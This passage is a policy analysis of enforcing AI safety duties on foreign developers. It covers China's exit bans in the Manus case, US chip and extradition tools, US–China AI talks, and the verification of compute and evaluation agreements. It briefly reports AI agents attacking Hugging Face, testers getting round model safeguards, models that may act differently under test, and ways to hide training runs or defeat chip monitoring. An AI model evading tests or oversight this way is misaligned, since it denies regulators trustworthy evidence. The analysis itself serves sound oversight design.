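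Congress could set the condition for removal in advance by forbidding BIS to delist a developer that was listed for refusing an evaluation until it had undergone one. The Senate's vote on ZTE suggests that there would be support for limiting a president's discretion in this way, though the final bill suggests there might not be enough. The drawback is that Washington could no longer end a dispute quickly if China cut off magnet exports again.

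Smaller penalties would be easier to keep out of the bargaining. During the truce, the United States listed Megaspeed's companies and sanctioned Zhisuan, a start-up, while it held back the package of more than 100 companies that included DeepSeek. Beijing has less reason to use its leverage to defend a reseller in Singapore than to defend a leading developer. However, Beijing would be most inclined to defend the companies whose models most need testing.

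## China's exit bans and the Manus case

An exit ban is an order that stops a named person from leaving a country. It hurts an individual, unlike China's rare-earth controls, which hurt foreign factories. In March 2026 China imposed exit bans on two founders of Manus, an AI company based in Singapore, while officials were deciding whether to undo its sale to Meta. By September Meta had given up the company.

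### From Beijing to Singapore and back

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and launched the agent in March 2025. The agent ran on other developers' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Manus was not a frontier developer.

Manus moved to Singapore in July 2025 and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). US restrictions may have prompted the move. US rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was reportedly looking into an investment in Manus by the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, adds that a Singaporean company could have bought Nvidia's best chips more easily.

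Meta announced in December that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. In January, China's commerce ministry said it would investigate whether the deal complied with Chinese law.

In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both lived in Singapore but attended the meeting. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

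On 27 April an NDRC office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the office's one-line statement gave no reasons. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".

### Undoing the sale

Reversing the sale took about four months. Gordon had thought it unclear how anyone could undo it, because the sale was complete, Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and investors such as Tencent had received their money.

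Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems in early June (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since 29 December, when Meta acquired the company. Regulators had told Manus that they would leave its operations alone once it separated from Meta, and planned to lift the founders' travel bans, according to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, a Hong Kong report based on the Financial Times. By early September, Manus was independent again under its original team (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

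Tencent and other early investors bought the shares back from Meta. In October Manus raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that officials had lifted the exit bans on both founders, and that Xiao was in Singapore for a product launch on 28 September, about six months after the bans began. The company is now hiring in Beijing and preparing a product for China. It still had more than a hundred employees in Singapore in December, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026).

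Beijing therefore reversed the change of ownership almost completely, and Chinese investors now own most of Manus. But Manus had access to Meta's systems for about five months, and Beijing could not undo whatever any Meta engineers learned about building agents from working with Manus staff in that time.

### The exit rules of September 2026

When officials stopped Xiao and Ji, they could rely on a 2013 law that lets government departments keep a citizen in China if the citizen's leaving might endanger national security or interests. The State Council, China's cabinet, has since added more specific grounds in Order 841, which was published on 31 July 2026 and took effect on 15 September.

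The ground for an exit ban that matters most for AI is in Article 4, which lets officials stop a citizen from leaving if he has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Another ground covers citizens who break the law abroad and endanger national security or interests. Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, says that either a State Council department or the person's provincial government can impose the second kind of ban, which lasts six months to three years from the person's return. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) gives that time limit only for offences abroad, so a ban for an export breach may have no fixed end.

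Article 6 lets officials keep a ban secret from the person it covers if disclosure might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, objects that people who do not know about a ban cannot ask a court to review it. He also expects the powers given to provinces to lead to uneven enforcement and abuse. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国出入境新规维护国安 明确多种限制出境情形* (2026) reports both his criticism and a defence by Cheng Xiezhong, a Beijing law professor, on the justice ministry's website. Cheng argues that the border is the place to stop Chinese citizens who go abroad to work in telephone fraud and illegal gambling. That is a sensible reason to restrict suspected fraudsters from leaving, but it does not support secret bans on engineers.

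CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that studies trade controls, mentions the Manus case in its *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) and thinks Article 4 gives such bans a clear legal basis. But officials reportedly questioned the founders about investment rules, and it is uncertain whether they would count a breach of those as a breach of the rules on technology trade. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn how broadly they apply only from cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

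### Travel permission and 23 controlled technologies

China also limits travel by AI staff who are not accused of wrongdoing. Since early 2026 it has restricted foreign trips by top AI professionals at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September officials began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed approval to go abroad, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). This account comes from unnamed sources, who did not know whether the requirement applied to the families of everyone already under restrictions. It is milder than an exit ban because officials can still approve trips, but executives whose families have to stay behind have a strong reason to return.

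On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until it issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

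The draft would also extend the reach of the exit rules, because Article 4 applies to people who break export controls, and each technology on the list adds a control they could break. Chinese law counts transfers through investment or technical cooperation as exports, along with sales. If the draft took effect, a founder who sold a company like Manus without a licence could face an exit ban under Article 4, even without a dispute about investment rules.

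### How the bans reached a Singaporean company

Chinese police could not have arrested anyone in Manus's Singapore office, but Xiao and Ji went to Beijing. A state can act against a person on its own territory, as Turkey did when Lieutenant Demons came ashore from the Lotus. Xiao and Ji's nationality also gave China a ground for regulating what they had done abroad. China may not have needed that ground, since Article 28 of the 2013 law lets officials stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case.

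A personal penalty can deter a company even if the company itself loses nothing. In the deterrence condition, *L* is the developer's loss, but the people who make the company's decisions can also suffer losses themselves. A founder who would let the company pay a $50 million fine might give up a deal to be allowed home to Singapore.

It is less clear that the bans caused Meta to give way. Xiao and Ji had already sold the company, so they could not return it by themselves. Meta also had reason to avoid a fight with Beijing, since it took more than $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers in China, many of whom sell to customers abroad. Tencent and several other investors are Chinese and could hardly ignore an order to help. Gordon points out that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving while it investigates them, so the bans' original purpose may have been to keep two witnesses available.

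Beijing has other ways to stop a sale when the company still does business in China. In the autumn of 2026 it blocked the Japanese group SoftBank from buying the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for $5.4 billion. The business included operations in China, which the two companies are now considering leaving out of the sale. Manus had already closed its Chinese operations, and its founders were probably the most valuable part of the company still within Beijing's reach.

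The founders could also shorten their bans. Regulators said what they wanted, and after Manus separated from Meta, officials let the founders travel. The United States never made Huawei or Zhipu such an offer. However, if Article 6 allows secret bans, a person under one doesn't know what would end it, and the threat can't influence him until he learns of the ban at the airport.

### Founders who leave earlier

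The Manus bans depended on two people accepting an invitation. The next founders to be invited will know what happened, and some will stay away. Gordon expects others to set up abroad from the start. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article, Bloomberg's reporters think that employees with specialist skills and global ambitions may likewise have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers.

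In a hypothetical example, a founder hopes to sell a stake for $100 million, and starting the company in China rather than Singapore saves $10 million. If the founder sees a 5 per cent chance that Beijing would block the sale and make the stake worthless, the expected loss is $5 million, which is less than the saving, so it makes sense to start in China. After the Manus case, the founder might put the chance at 30 per cent, which raises the expected loss to $30 million and makes Singapore the better choice.

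But the stake can still have value after a blocked sale. Less than six months after the block, Manus raised money at twice Meta's price. If the founder expected to recover $80 million after a block, the expected loss would be 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million, and China would again be the better choice. This may be why Beijing eventually treated Manus gently. The calculation leaves out being barred from leaving the country for six months, which some founders would pay a great deal to avoid.

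Exit bans also don't reach foreign employees who never visit China, and they don't keep the technology in the country. A researcher in Hangzhou can send model weights abroad without leaving the city, and a company that publishes its weights makes them available to everyone. A founder under a ban can still run a foreign office by video call. A ban does help keep experience in China, such as knowledge of why earlier training runs failed, which is much harder to put in a file. It can therefore limit the loss of talent, but it does almost nothing to prevent the release of a dangerous model.

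### Two American ways of reaching people

The chip rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 require US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips at a plant in China, even if every machine and part is foreign. Someone who ignores this requirement risks up to twenty years in prison.

Within days of the American rule, ASML, the Dutch maker of chip tools, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies, who had to get a licence, leave or stop doing the restricted work. China's ban on Xiao and Ji worked only because they came back to China, while the American rule covers citizens wherever they live. But the United States can't arrest citizens who stay in Shanghai, and they can also renounce their citizenship. Gerald Yin,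 the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, gave up his American citizenship and became a Chinese national again.

The other method is to have a person arrested in a third country. On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and its founder's daughter, while she was changing planes in Vancouver. The United States wanted to try her on charges that she had misled HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, leading the bank to clear payments through New York. The US government had no power over her in China and could not arrest her in Canada itself, so it depended on its extradition treaty with Canada.

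Nine days after the arrest, China retaliated against Canada for helping by detaining two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. Donald Trump told Reuters that month that he would intervene in Meng's case if that would help a trade deal with China, which made the prosecution look negotiable. Meng fought extradition for almost three years while on bail in Vancouver. In September 2021 she admitted to American prosecutors that she had made untrue statements to the bank, and they agreed to postpone and later drop the charges. She flew home, and China released the two Canadians the same day. Another government that gets such a request about the head of a Chinese AI developer will remember China's retaliation against Canada.

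### Could these powers enforce a safety duty?

No government appears to have used an exit ban, a limit on its citizens' work abroad or an extradition request to make a developer test a model. The exit bans in the Manus case concerned a sale, the American limit on work abroad concerned chips, and the extradition request for Meng concerned fraud.

A government has better tools than exit bans for controlling a domestic developer. Beijing could order DeepSeek to delay a release, which would protect people more directly than keeping its engineers in China. Exit bans add to these powers only when a company has moved abroad and its leaders still visit. China could require an evaluation for its new export licences, then use Article 4 against anyone who deployed a restricted model overseas without one. Preventing misuse is already one of the draft's stated aims. But the controls apply to exports,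 so they would not cover a dangerous model offered only in China.

The United States could copy its chip rule and forbid Americans to work for foreign developers that skip evaluations. Such a rule would be easy to write, but it would probably have little effect on the leading Chinese laboratories, because much of China's elite AI workforce developed inside its own companies after ChatGPT appeared. It would have more effect on developers in Europe or the Gulf that recruit Americans.

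Countries normally extradite people only for conduct that both treat as a crime. Meng's lawyers argued that her conduct would not have been a crime in Canada, and the case could proceed only after the judge ruled that it would have been fraud there. Few if any countries treat releasing an untested model as a crime, and California's S.B. 53 provides only for civil fines. Governments would have to agree on an offence before they could extradite anyone for it, so this obstacle lies in the content of the rules rather than in enforcement reach.

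China's permission system also hinders safety work, because researchers from different countries sometimes need to meet to test models together or agree on how to test them. The system makes meeting harder for the people whose knowledge would be most useful. A rule against Americans working with some Chinese developers might also deter evaluators.

### The right to leave

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this right by law where necessary for purposes such as national security or public order. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so it is not bound as countries that have ratified it are.

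In 1999, the United Nations committee that oversees the covenant considered a very similar case and said that a state may not stop someone from leaving merely because he holds state secrets. Requiring engineers who know how to train a strong model to get permission to leave seems to fail that test, since it restricts them for what they know. Restricting their spouses and children is even harder to defend, because they may know no secrets.

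Other governments also stop people from leaving. American courts often take a defendant's passport as a condition of bail, and the State Department can deny a passport to someone with a large unpaid tax debt. Meng spent far longer under restrictions in Vancouver than Xiao did in China. But she knew the charge and her lawyers could contest it in open court, whereas Xiao and Ji learned of their bans in a meeting with officials.

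A safety law could work like bail. A prosecutor would charge the director who approved the release of an untested model, a judge would decide whether to take the director's passport, and the director would get it back once evaluators had tested the model. This would meet much of Gao's objection, and it would not restrict families or junior researchers. But the charge would give the director notice, and a director who was already abroad might stay there.

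## What a compute agreement or an evaluation agreement would have to enforce

Governments could more easily extradite a negligent director, or attach a safety test to a chip licence, if they first agreed on what a developer must do. The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks in 2026 but have not announced any duty that a developer could breach. Two kinds of agreement could create such a duty. A compute agreement would limit or monitor large-scale training, or the chips used for it. An evaluation agreement would require frontier models to undergo or pass set tests, with results that other countries could trust.

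### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next session due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet and adds that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", for AI. The Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*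 (2026), lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and does not use the American term. The difference would matter in a treaty because Trump uses the term for AI in general, while researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people. A rule about superintelligence might therefore not cover today's models.

Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, also found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be an obvious example of an incident, but nothing in the published terms would have required the US government to report it to China.

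On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is the closest they have come to an evaluation agreement, though sharing a method does not commit either country to using it. Neither government appears to have published results from the November session.

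Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but there is no mention of an agreement on guardrails. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

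A day later, Bessent described a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. An officer who approves a computer's list of 500 targets in one minute is, at least formally, involved in the decision. In 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a much narrower but less ambiguous commitment.

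Limited enforcement reach cannot explain these gaps, because neither government needs power over the other's developers to define an incident or a minimum. Some of the vagueness is deliberate, at least on the American side. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Talks can still help countries agree on limits later. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test less than two months later. But diplomats had been negotiating over tests since 1958 and had already argued at length about what to ban and how to detect violations. Public statements on AI contain little evidence of comparable work.

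### The steps of a compute agreement

Researchers outside government have done more of it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft of a compute agreement. The institute's researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction, so the terms are severe. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models.

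The ban would start at a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek's R1 again would be illegal, because it took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many researchers use as a unit of measurement, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, it performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a hundred days, so about 290 H100s could reach the banned level in that time.

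Members would begin by declaring their chips, and the others would check the declarations against sales and shipping records. This is partly possible already. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it has identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it has looked just for large sites. Both figures come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could verify and enforce such agreements.

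At the declared sites, inspectors would have to determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Conventional training makes thousands of chips exchange large amounts of data in step, which shows up in network traffic and power use. The two have become harder to tell apart because developers now do a lot of training by having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforcing what works, and much of that process looks like ordinary use.

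Inspectors would not have to watch every chip. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. An inspector would pick chips at random, read the records and ask the owner to show what training had produced those weights. If a secret run uses a fraction *f* of the declared chips and the inspector samples *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one chip from the run is

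1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a country has declared a million chips and a secret run uses 10,000 of them, an inspector who samples 300 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one used in the run. If the run uses only 1,000 chips, the inspector must sample about 3,000 for the same chance. The method works only if owners cannot falsify the records, and it cannot detect a run on undeclared chips.

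The last step is the response to a breach, and it would have to be fast. A country with 100,000 monitored H100s could expel the inspectors and complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Chip bans and financial sanctions would mostly take effect too late. By comparison, other governments had almost four years to react to North Korea, which expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and first tested a weapon in October 2006.

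Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. But they analyse only technical feasibility and set aside questions of sovereignty, and an operator will leave the power on if its government has ordered it to breach the agreement.

One way to enforce a compute agreement is to build the penalty into the chip. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it receives a new signed code at regular intervals, perhaps once a month. If each side had to approve the other's codes, either could stop a violator's chips without sending anyone across a border. But either could also use that power in an unrelated dispute to disable chips in the other's hospitals and banks. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing.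 Beijing is therefore unlikely to accept American codes for its chips, and Washington would probably reject Chinese ones.

That leaves the penalty in Fearon's model, in which the injured side stops cooperating and resumes its own training. This threat works well if the injured side would catch up quickly, but it is weaker if a month's head start would be decisive.

### Countries that stay out

A deal between two countries would not stop a third. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

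The draft agreement therefore offers member countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that refuse to join would face export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, along with economic sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the coalition would "disrupt" development that threatened the agreement.

The export controls would be very strong against most countries. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A country outside the coalition could not replace these suppliers in any reasonable time. It could still use the chips it already had, which would be a serious problem if it had bought a hundred thousand of them before the agreement began.

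The growth of a separate Chinese supply chain has weakened American chip controls, but the draft does not need to solve that problem, because China would be a founding member and would control its own factories. The draft depends instead on political will, which Scher and colleagues concede does not exist. They also concede that their plan would give up the American lead and cost industry heavily.

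### The enforcement breaking point

Even a determined coalition might struggle more each year to enforce its agreement, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the threshold, in FLOP or a similar unit, at which a policy stops working. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings and there are many more buildings to check.

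Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. At the rate used above, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, so satellites may miss a training run of that length if it uses less than roughly that much compute.

| Compute needed for a dangerous model | H100s for a 100-day run | Power | Would satellites find the site? |
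|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Very probably |
| 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 MW | Borderline |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | They may miss it |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW | They would probably miss it |

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP when the agreement starts. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that trend continued, the training run would be small enough to escape satellite detection after about a year. After four and a half years, the requirement would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 290 chips needed would fit in one room and draw about as much power as a large supermarket. A cheat willing to train for 300 days would need only a third as many chips. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a hidden 10-megawatt site could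 carry out a larger run.

The draft agreement bans runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, so from the first day satellites would be of little use for policing the smallest banned runs. Governments would have to rely on purchase records, informants and surprise inspections. These methods also have limits, because a small site employs few people and leaves little paperwork.

The search gets easier if the coalition tracks every new chip from the factory, because inspectors then only have to find the chips that existed before the agreement. This is a good reason to start tracking early, even before governments agree on any limit. Koopmanschap and Barten counted eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and found that they focused most on monitoring declared chips and less on the other two tasks.

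Scher and colleagues would also slow the fall in the amount of compute that training requires, by banning research that makes training much more efficient or brings superintelligence closer. This ban would be far more intrusive than a limit on chips, since a researcher can come up with a good idea using only a notebook. They would enforce it through interviews and whistleblower protection. They accept that their agreement carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the present course carries more.

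All of this concerns *p* in the deterrence condition, the chance of detection. Even a country that can bankrupt any developer cannot deter a training run it has no realistic chance of finding.

### The steps of an evaluation agreement

An evaluation agreement could leave training unlimited. The United States and China might agree, for example, that neither will let a developer release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Both have an interest in such a rule because a pathogen made with one country's model could kill people in the other.

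The governments in an evaluation agreement would first need a shared test. If they publish the questions, developers can train their models on them, and some of the questions would help a weapon maker. If one government keeps the questions secret, the other cannot tell whether they are fair. The governments could agree on a method and each write its own questions, but then they would have to compare results from different tests.

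An evaluation agreement would also have to specify the number of tasks and attempts, because both affect whether a model that should fail can pass by chance. Suppose a model fails if it solves more than 20 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that would solve 25 per cent in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of passing a test with 50 tasks. If the developer may submit three slightly different versions, each on fresh tasks, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 60 per cent. With 500 tasks, the model would pass a single attempt less than 1 per cent of the time. The agreement would also have to specify how much time and which tools the model gets, since these affect its score. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

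Next, the testers need access to the model. Using it over the internet lets them measure what it does, but they may need a version without its safety filters to learn what someone who stole the model could do with it. They also have to confirm that the developer releases the same model they tested. A developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, without revealing the weights. But developers update their models often, and even a harmless correction changes the fingerprint, so somebody has to decide which updates require a new test.

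Both governments must trust the tester. US testing of DeepSeek's models shows how difficult this would be. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several of the models, which it could download without permission. It reported that the most secure of them obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The finding may well be sound, but Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, and a Chinese official would reasonably see the centre as a competitor's laboratory.

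Finally, the governments have to agree on what happens when a model fails an evaluation. The obvious consequence is that the developer's government delays the release until the developer fixes the model. China could order this, and so could the EU for models sold in Europe, but the US government would need a new law to order such delays generally.

Enforcement reach matters less in an evaluation agreement than in a compute agreement, at least between countries that join. Each government already controls its own developers, and a public release that skipped the test would be easy to see. The difficult cases are a model that barely passed, a badly run test, and a developer that used a dangerous model internally without telling anyone. Two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about whether it passed, whereas under a compute limit an inspector with proof of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP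 can show that it broke the rule. A larger penalty would make disagreement over a test result more bitter and give a developer more reason to conceal a bad one.

Enforcement reach becomes important again with countries outside the agreement. If a developer in a non-member country releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, members are largely limited to the chip, market and payment restrictions that states can already impose.

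### Britain's AI Security Institute

The best existing template for a tester is Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. At the Bletchley summit that November, leading developers and a group of mostly Western governments backed government testing of new models before release. China attended but did not endorse the testing plan.

The institute relied on the companies to give it access voluntarily. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not let it test models before release. But later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release.

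By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had found a way round the safeguards of every system it examined, although this was getting harder. Its experts needed ten minutes to get round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. A company that wants to fix its safeguards has good reason to welcome such testers, which helps explain why developers cooperate with an institute that cannot punish them.

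This supports the managerial view of Chayes and Chayes, who thought that help and openness often achieve more than sanctions. The institute has technical skill and something to offer, but the companies have risked little by letting it in. A developer might be much less willing to do so if a bad result would automatically delay a product worth billions.

The institute would also be the wrong tester for China, because it belongs to Britain, a close American ally, and works with British security agencies. In 2024, ten founding members, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China, launched an international network of such institutes, and they have run joint tests to find out why their results differ. A Chinese association for AI safety, which began work in 2025, could become a counterpart, but the two sides would have to work together on a few harmless models before anyone gave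 access to a secret one.

### Which verification methods are ready

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Safe AI Forum whose contributors include Chinese and American scholars, starts with the claims a country would make. "We develop AI safely" is impossible to check, but "this site trained no model above 10²⁵ FLOP in March" is specific enough to be true or false. The paper distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based ways of checking such claims and treats them as complementary. It says the mechanisms differ in maturity and need further research and testing.

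Oversight by people such as inspectors and auditors is the most mature approach, because governments already know how to run inspections, even between enemies. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors were stationed outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk until 2001. They could X-ray part of a large canister leaving the plant to check that it did not hold a banned missile, without seeing the rest of the design. AI inspectors could begin with similarly limited access, such as power records and interviews with staff. But they cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them, so inspections alone would not be enough to verify compliance.

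A proof lets an outsider check a claim by calculation. Fingerprinting model weights is already possible and takes almost no computing. Rerunning part of a declared training run is harder. The inspector starts from one saved version of the model, repeats the training steps that led to a later saved version, and compares the result with that version. Different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so a small mismatch does not prove cheating. The inspector also needs the developer's data and code, and the two sides would have to build a computer they both trusted to keep these secret.

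Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid that problem, because they show that a calculation is correct without revealing what went into it. In 2024 one such method, zkLLM, took up to fifteen minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a calculation that normally takes a fraction of a second. Frontier models are far larger, and a training run repeats such calculations an enormous number of times, so a treaty should not rely on this method yet.

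Infrastructure-based checks use the chips and the buildings around them. Some of the technology they need already exists. Recent Nvidia chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, and the time a chip takes to reply to a trusted server limits how far away it can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This could detect a chip's move from Texas to Shanghai, but not a move within the same city.

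These features were mostly designed to protect a customer from outsiders, but a treaty would need them to guard against the owner. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat several of the leading protections with less than $1,000 of equipment, and could also undermine Nvidia's. Sealed monitors attached to the network cables might be harder to fool. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, who examined such devices in 2025, thought they could eventually work but said many of the necessary technologies had not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

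An evaluation agreement could start with human testers, interviews and fingerprints of the weights, all of which already exist, though it would miss some cheating, especially with internal models. A compute agreement could start with declarations and visits to large sites, but a ban with a threshold as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would need monitoring equipment that nobody has shown to work against a determined government.

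### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues' 2023 proposal to certify countries would reduce the need to inspect foreign developers, because the international body would check only whether each country regulates its own developers adequately. Members would withhold AI hardware from uncertified countries and ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from those countries. Certification could require a country to apply both restrictions, so one that kept trading with outsiders would risk losing its own certificate.

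The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly rates foreign countries' aviation regulators, and each rating affects every airline in that country. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones, however safe the individual airline was. Mexico reformed its law and regained the higher rating in September 2023. The penalty worked because the airlines wanted American passengers and their government knew what it had to fix.

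Certification suits evaluations fairly well. Reviewers could confirm that a national regulator has trained staff, legal powers and a record of delaying models that fail, without seeing any model weights. But they would be trusting that regulator to report honestly, which is a large assumption when the developer is a national champion.

The import ban is the weakest part because a customs officer cannot tell whether engineers used an uncertified model to design a car. Parties to the Montreal Protocol faced the same difficulty with goods such as solvent-washed circuit boards, and in 1993 they decided banning their import was not feasible. A ban on selling access to the models would be easier to enforce. The hardware ban would also be easier to enforce because few companies make the chips.

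The standard would also have to be one the most powerful countries could meet. If certification required a national law requiring tests before release, the United States would not qualify today. Taiwan would then have to stop shipping Nvidia's chips to American data centres, which no Taiwanese government that relies on American protection would do.

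## The tools compared, and the states that could use them

A certificate matters only if a country loses something by not having one. States have five main tools for imposing a loss on a developer abroad. The table compares them on the five questions from the ozone example. It also shows who holds each tool, how soon it causes a loss, and whether anyone has used it for AI safety.

| | EU market access | Dollar clearing | Foreign direct product rule | Entity List | Exit bans |
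|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The EU, and other states with many customers | The United States | The United States | The United States | China, and other states over people on their soil |
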